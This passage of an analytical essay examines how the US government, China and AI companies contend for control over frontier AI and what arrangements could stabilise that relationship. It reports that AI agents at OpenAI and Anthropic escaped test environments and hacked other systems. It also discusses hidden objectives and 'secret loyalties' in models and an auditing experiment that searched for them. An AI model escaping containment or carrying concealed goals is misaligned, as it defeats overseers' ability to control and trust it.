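The Washington court deferred much more to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September the majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic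 a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

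For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, and the wider ban is blocked. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the military was about to finish moving its classified work to other companies' models. So the Pentagon decides what runs on its systems, but it failed to change what Anthropic sells. Both could walk away because the Pentagon had other suppliers and the contract, worth at most $100 million a year, was about a third of one percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue by April.

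The government's separation from Anthropic is incomplete. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it offered first for defending computer networks. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, began using it within weeks. A March injunction allowed this, but it is odd to use the product of a company suspected of sabotage. The government could do without Claude as a general assistant but apparently did not want to give up the best available model for finding security flaws. If a single company had a long lead in something the military needed, it would have much more leverage in the next dispute.

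### Permission

An executive order of June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" under which AI companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. PYMNTS attributes the decision to concerns that the models lacked proper safeguards. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

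Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration now licenses AI models in practice, though much about the system is unsettled. No statute requires a licence for an AI model, but officials can refuse one anyway. The executive branch therefore has the final say over releasing a top model, at least when it chooses to use it. American radio was in the reverse position in 1912, when the law required a licence but officials could not refuse one.

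This is quick, which matters when AI capabilities change within months, but it gives companies little to rely on. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Companies can't plan to meet a standard they aren't shown, and they may suspect that their standing with the White House matters as much as their safeguards. Anthropic had good reason to wonder about this, since Commerce acted while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, though no available evidence shows that the lawsuit and Commerce's action were connected.

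By early December members of Congress had put forward three main proposals that would replace this discretion with law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mostly in how much a company must do before it acts:

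- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make them liable for harm their models do to third parties without being told to. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

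None of these bills has become law. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Congress did with atomic energy in 1946, but it falls far short because private owners would keep both the models and the knowledge of how to build them.

### Secrecy

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. On 5 December the companies said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the government first, and they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

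The state has less power here than it had over the atomic scientists, because no law makes mathematics "born secret", as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did for nuclear weapons. The NSA faced a similar limit around 1980, after academics had invented powerful new codes in public. It settled for a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could send it their papers before publication. As of December 2026, the companies seem to have the final say, and so far they have chosen to keep the methods secret.

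A pause at two companies might also achieve little. They made their discoveries separately, which suggests that a third developer with a similar model could make them too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure and against slowing the research, saying no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The argument for a pause is that even a few months could help, because every bank and ministry has to replace its vulnerable systems before an attacker learns what the companies know.

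### Inspection

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff members of the evaluator METR would work with access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

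The evaluators have less power than bank examiners. A bank can't send its examiners away, and their agency can order it to fix any serious problems they find. AI companies invite the evaluators in and decide what to do about their findings. The evaluators can embarrass a company by publishing, which may be very useful. Government officials could gain most from the evaluators by learning from them what to ask for.

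The European Union has the legal powers that these evaluators lack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, and by mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

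Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption prevents the Commission from regulating this kind of testing. If they are right, the EU can decide what companies sell to Europeans but has little say over what happens in a San Francisco laboratory, where the accidents took place. It also has leverage only over companies that want European customers. That includes every leading American developer today, but a developer that used its best systems mainly for its own research would have less to lose.

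### China

China's government had legal control over public chatbots almost from the start. Since August 2023, companies that offer one have had to pass a security assessment and register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which had registered 346 by March 2025. The state also uses "golden shares", small stakes with special rights. In April 2021 a state-backed firm took 1 percent of a subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and now makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. The subsidiary holds some of ByteDance's most important Chinese licences, and the stake came with the right to appoint one of its three directors. That is more power than anyone has described in OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake.

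Chinese authorities also direct companies less formally. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. That September, according to the Financial Times, the Cyberspace Administration told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Several of the companies had planned to order tens of thousands of the chips. An American company given such an order could at least have challenged it in court.

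The Chinese state has the final say over every means of controlling AI companies, but it has not used that power to keep them small. The 2023 rules were looser than the published draft and exempt systems that the public cannot use, which leaves developers fairly free to train what they like. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, and Jack Ma both attended a meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025. The party needs these people to compete with the United States. Despite its authority over companies such as ByteDance, it still cannot provide them with enough of the best chips.

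### Influence in the other direction

American AI companies also try to influence the government. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, by MIT Technology Review's count, though Meta spent about $24 million that year. The larger sums go into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a fund that supports Trump. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that wants stronger safeguards.

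People from the industry also hold office. In 2025 Trump made the venture capitalist David Sacks his chief adviser on AI, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, came from the data company Scale. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is a former Uber executive.

All this has had mixed results for the industry, which has been much better at preventing general rules than at protecting any one company from the president. Many AI companies wanted Congress to stop the states from regulating AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump gave the companies part of what they wanted through an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Republican members of Congress tried repeatedly to constrain the industry over job losses and child safety, and Lichtenberg writes that the White House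 rebuffed them each time. But the White House also pulled Anthropic's models off the market.

### Who is absorbing whom?

The six essays in *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) differ on this. They focus more on a handful of technology billionaires than on AI, but their two main readings apply easily to AI.

Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler think the American state is conscripting its technology companies. Scholars used to describe the owners of global business as a class that had risen above any single government. Taggart and Schindler argue that if this was ever true, it no longer is, because of rivalry with China. Altman launched Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, at the White House in January 2025 and presented it as a project for the United States and its allies. Intel rebuilt its plans around federal subsidies. Apple tried to stay neutral by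 moving some production to India and Vietnam, and the administration reprimanded it for not moving production home. Events in 2026 have mostly supported Taggart and Schindler's view, especially the 19 days in June when Anthropic could not sell its best models.

Maha Rafi Atal, Sarah Logan and Alina Utrata emphasise capture. Atal points out that many technology founders hold shares with extra votes, so no one inside their companies can restrain them, and that technology billionaires gave nearly $400 million to Trump's 2024 campaign. Logan notes that the administration then abandoned an international tax agreement meant to stop companies such as Google and Amazon from shifting their profits abroad. She also describes influence that doesn't come from campaign money, since a company that millions of people use every day can threaten to leave a country, as American platforms did over Australia's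 media law.

Utrata thinks the newest kind of capture works through computers. The owner of a system that the state depends on can switch it off, without having to persuade an official as a lobbyist does. In 2022 Elon Musk reportedly cut Ukrainian forces off from his Starlink satellites during an offensive. In another essay in the forum, Erin Lockwood quotes a Pentagon official who recalled meeting after meeting about what to do, because "it wasn't like we could hold him in breach of contract". Amazon claimed in 2020 to host computing for more than 6,000 government agencies around the world.

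Hegseth's Pentagon feared the same thing from Anthropic, but the evidence went against this. Starlink's owner operates the satellites, whereas the military runs its own copy of Claude, which Anthropic cannot access. Utrata's argument is therefore strongest when the supplier keeps operating the system after the sale, which a government can address in the contract.

Her other main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Musk led in early 2025. Its staff demanded access to the computer systems of one agency after another, and court documents show that they obtained the ability to change the code behind the Treasury's payments. Utrata calls this a corporate takeover of the state, but she also suggests that the administration wanted the payment system in order to freeze money that Congress had already approved. On that account, Trump used Musk to get around Congress. Musk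 left within months and quarrelled with Trump in public. Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that takes American astronauts into orbit, then backed down the same day. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed the contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. This suggests that the two men depended on each other and that neither could easily overrule the other.

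The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that absorption better describes what happens when the American executive confronts a single AI company, while capture better explains why Congress has passed so little. These readings conflict less than they seem to because they describe different parts of the state. The White House has gained power over the companies partly by going around Congress, and the companies have tolerated this partly because Congress might do something more lasting.

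That leaves both sides with a commitment problem. A company that accepts the president's terms today has no statute to hold him to, and the next president can change them. The government relies on voluntary access, which a company could withdraw once its models mattered more. The arrangement also makes it hard to judge the instruments by their targets, because the discretion that let officials remove two models within days over missing safeguards is much like the discretion that Judge Lin found they had used to punish a critic. In the Washington case, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military officers and employees of OpenAI and Google all filed briefs on Anthropic's side. Few of them would want an AI company to decide how the military fights, but they seem to have been more worried about a government that can ruin a company for saying no.

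## What arrangements could make absorption work at speed?

Washington and the AI companies have terms that either side could drop next year. Under Powell's condition, such a bargain breaks down if the newcomer's power grows in one period by more than a fight would destroy. An arrangement can therefore help by slowing the shift, by making a fight more destructive, or by binding the newcomer to a promise it would otherwise break once it was strong.

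In the earlier example, the newcomer's chance of winning a showdown rose from 30 to 80 percent in a year. The incumbent would not have fought if the chance had risen only to 61 percent, or if a fight had destroyed 30 percent of the benefits instead of 20. It also would not have fought if the newcomer could have bound itself to leave the incumbent about 51 percent of all later benefits, instead of the 36 percent it could otherwise count on. These changes are moderate, so an arrangement could prevent a fight while falling well short of controlling a company.

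### Shares and pledges

A company can hand over part of its ownership while it is still weak. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put that stock into a new public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The fund would have voting shares and aim to pay Americans a yearly dividend. OpenAI has offered a 5 percent stake to help start a fund that would invest in companies that use AI as well as those that build it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government*.

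A share is safer than a promise because the transfer happens before the company becomes powerful. But courts still have to enforce the shareholder's rights. If the board withholds dividends, issues new shares or moves the business into another company, the shareholder has to sue. Shares therefore hardly protect the public at all from a company that can ignore court rulings, though they work fairly well if the company only becomes very rich.

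Voting shares raise the opposite worry. Nothing stops a later Congress from repeating a "one-time" tax, so the companies would have to trust a government that had just gained power at their expense. A stake would also give the government a reason to go easy on regulation and, as Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, a reason to make sure the companies never fail. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) mentions putting the shares into "Trump accounts", investment accounts created for American children by a 2025 law. A president would find it harder to use millions of small holdings to influence a company, but their owners would also find it harder to overrule one.

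*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies pledge in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. A company would owe nothing until its yearly profits passed 0.1 percent of world output. It would then owe 1 percent of any further profits up to 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those up to 10 percent, and half of anything above that. A company that made $5 trillion in profit in a year, in a world economy of $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion.

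Signing early is cheap because the windfall is unlikely. If a company has a 1 percent chance of such profits in 2060, the pledge costs it about $649 million in today's terms. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall, but they argue for the clause because it requires persuading only a few companies and the money could go to people in any country.

The AI researcher Jan Leike made the strongest objection to the clause in 2020, in a note that O'Keefe later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. Leike argued that a company with $11 trillion in yearly profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. If the drafters had spent $10 million on making the clause watertight, the company could outspend them a million to one. Leike doubted that any court had seen a case where one side outspent the other by much more than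 a thousand to one. One reader replied that extra legal spending soon stops helping, because the judge and the evidence matter more.

The company might not need to outspend anyone to escape its promise to share windfall profits. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, argues that under English law, breaking the clause would usually be cheaper than keeping it. Courts don't award damages for losses that were only "remote speculation", and a trillion-dollar windfall may seem speculative before it happens. They also won't order a company to carry out a promise for which it received nothing in return. And the company could sell its technology to a buyer unaware of the promise before the profits came. Promising a unique class of shares would partly solve the problem, because English courts are more willing to enforce a promise of something the other side can't buy elsewhere.

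Investors may also prefer companies that have not signed. If every company signed, this problem would disappear, and the clause might also slow a race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race in which the winner gives away part of the prize, so the companies compete for a smaller one. But the clause would do little to reassure a government that feared a company's power. In the $5 trillion example, the company keeps about nine-tenths of the profit, and the recipients get money but no say over the company.

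### Seeing the build-up

Debs and Monteiro found that hidden build-ups are the dangerous ones, which is a strong argument for reporting. Forethought wants developers to disclose what their models can do, including models they use only internally, and who is using them, and with how much computing power. If publishing this information would help an attacker, the company should still inform many of its own employees, independent auditors, government officials, and legislators from every major party. If only the president's staff received the reports, the president would gain an advantage over Congress as well as over the company.

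The main objection is that making a shift in power visible does not make it smaller. Visibility prevents conflict only if it deters the newcomer from building the capability, and a company racing its competitors may not feel free to stop. The government could then use the company's reports to decide when to act against it. Reporting would still make it less likely that a government seizes a harmless company by mistake. Evaluators such as METR already provide some of this information, but only when companies invite them to.

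### Several hands on the same capability

If several companies and several branches of government have comparable systems, none of them can take much by force. Forethought would share different capabilities with different people:

- Several government bodies should oversee military capabilities, which should not spread widely.
- People who defend critical systems should get hacking capabilities before anyone else does.
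- A company's employees and auditors should have its best AI research tools, so that its leaders cannot build in a secret loyalty that nobody else is able to detect.
- The public should usually have AI that is good at strategy and planning.

Forethought also proposes rules for legitimate use. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and orders might need approval from several senior officials. Government systems should not serve a party's interests. Outsiders would need deep access to check whether these rules are followed. In an experiment Forethought cites, auditors searched a model for an objective that its trainers had hidden. Teams that could examine the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not.

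Forethought suggested in April 2025 that companies write limits into their government contracts, since a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. Less than a year later, the Pentagon tried and failed to change Anthropic's terms, but it could still replace Anthropic. Contract limits will probably last only if most of the leading suppliers insist on them or Congress makes them law.

This conflicts with another of Forethought's rules, that armed forces should build their AI with several developers so that no single company can put a secret loyalty into all of it. With several suppliers, a government can also more easily drop one that objects.

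Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but still expects them to help because many people who might seize power would do so only if given an easy opportunity. That is plausible for an official who drifts towards a coup, but less so for one who plans it and starts by dismissing the auditors.

### Slowing down

A limit on how fast capability may grow, such as the draft SAFE AI Act would allow, directly slows the shift in power. With the earlier numbers, the bargain holds if the newcomer's rise is spread over four years instead of one.

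Slow adapters, including government departments and large firms with complementary assets, would gain the most from a limit. A limit that kept every developer at its current level would favor the leader, and one that applied only to the most advanced models would favor the developers behind it. If the government exempted its own projects, it could use the time to catch up with the companies, which would then have good reason to fear seizure. A limit would therefore need to apply to the state's own laboratories too.

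Competition is the usual reason to doubt that such limits would last. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI development to a commons that everyone overuses. Each developer does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. The paper also compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and judges it harder to control on most of them.

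The argument depends on what developers want. If each would hold back as long as the others did, they need only assurance that the others are doing so, which inspection could provide. A government can also change the incentives of domestic companies by punishing those that break the limit, but it can't punish a laboratory in another country.

### Whom each arrangement restrains

Some arrangements that restrain a company would also give a president more power over it.

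| Arrangement | Whom it restrains | Whom it could strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| Public shares without votes | Nobody much | The company, if the government comes to rely on its profits |
| Half of the voting shares in a public fund | The company | Whoever appoints the fund's managers |
| Windfall clause | The company, while courts can enforce it | The people who distribute the money |
| Reports to the executive alone | The company | The president, over both the company and Congress |
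| Reports to several bodies | The company and the president | Congress and the auditors |
| Several suppliers of military AI | A company with a hidden loyalty in its systems | The government, over a supplier that refuses |
| No single commander of military AI | The president and the generals | Courts and the legislature |
| Limit on the pace of capability | The company | The government, if it exempts itself |

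### The nuclear bargain

No court can enforce such arrangements between states. States came closest to co-optation with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. It recognises only the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire a nuclear weapon and lets international inspectors check its nuclear material. In return, these members get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any of the five can block an amendment to the treaty.

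The treaty has done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan probably explain part of this. The bargain also fits Powell's condition fairly well, because building a bomb takes years and requires large plants, so inspectors have time to notice.

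The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed in several ways. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq was a member but hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice, so a country can accept the benefits of membership and leave once it is close to being able to build a bomb.

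The nuclear powers' promise to disarm was weaker still, with no deadline or penalty, and none of the five has done so. The members' review conferences of 2015, 2022 and May 2026 all ended in deadlock. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each deadlock to a dispute over a single regional issue, most recently Iran.

A similar treaty for AI might offer countries access to the best models if they agreed not to build their own. But a country can grow rich without nuclear weapons, and giving up control over AI might harm it much more than giving up the bomb. Copying a model is also far easier than building an enrichment plant, so inspectors might have days to notice a breach instead of years.

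### Can the strongest state reassure the others?

Inspectors may also have to reassure weaker states about the strongest one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what happens if the United States develops powerful AI well before its rivals. They doubt that this lead would let it dominate other countries, but a rival that expected to be dominated might attack first. They therefore ask how the United States could show that it would not threaten a rival's survival even if it could.

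They identify two problems. The "power shift" problem is that today's evidence and penalties may mean little once the United States is far stronger. A fine that would hurt now might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. The "type shift" problem is that a sincere government may change its mind, either because other people take office or because the same people come to want more as domination becomes possible.

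A simple version of their model shows how demanding this is. Suppose an aggressive government would gain $V$ by dominating its rival and would pay a penalty $m$ for breaking its promise not to. It keeps the promise only if

$$m \ge V.$$

Fear for its reputation would probably not be enough to make a dominant country keep its promises. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and such a country needs less goodwill from others. Spending money in advance to prove good intentions fails too, because an aggressive government would also pay to avoid being attacked while it was still vulnerable.

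Collateral is more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The United States would then have more to lose from a fight for as long as the chips stayed there. But a country strong enough to attack its rival might also retake the chips, though it would have to strike both places at once. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today.

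They also consider penalties that take effect automatically. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this provision in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. Iran was much weaker than the countries imposing the penalty.

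A more direct guarantee would be AI systems that refuse to help attack another country, but developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that no secret system existed, which might mean tracking computing power throughout the United States. Making every later generation of AI inherit the refusal would be risky because people might then be unable to correct a faulty system.

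Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure whether AI could bring such dominance or whether the United States wants it, which is the more likely case. Reassurance then only has to keep rivals' fear below the level at which they would attack, and only until they catch up.

Some of the easier measures would also restrain a president at home. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, and could tighten the rules for reporting covert operations. Such laws would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours.
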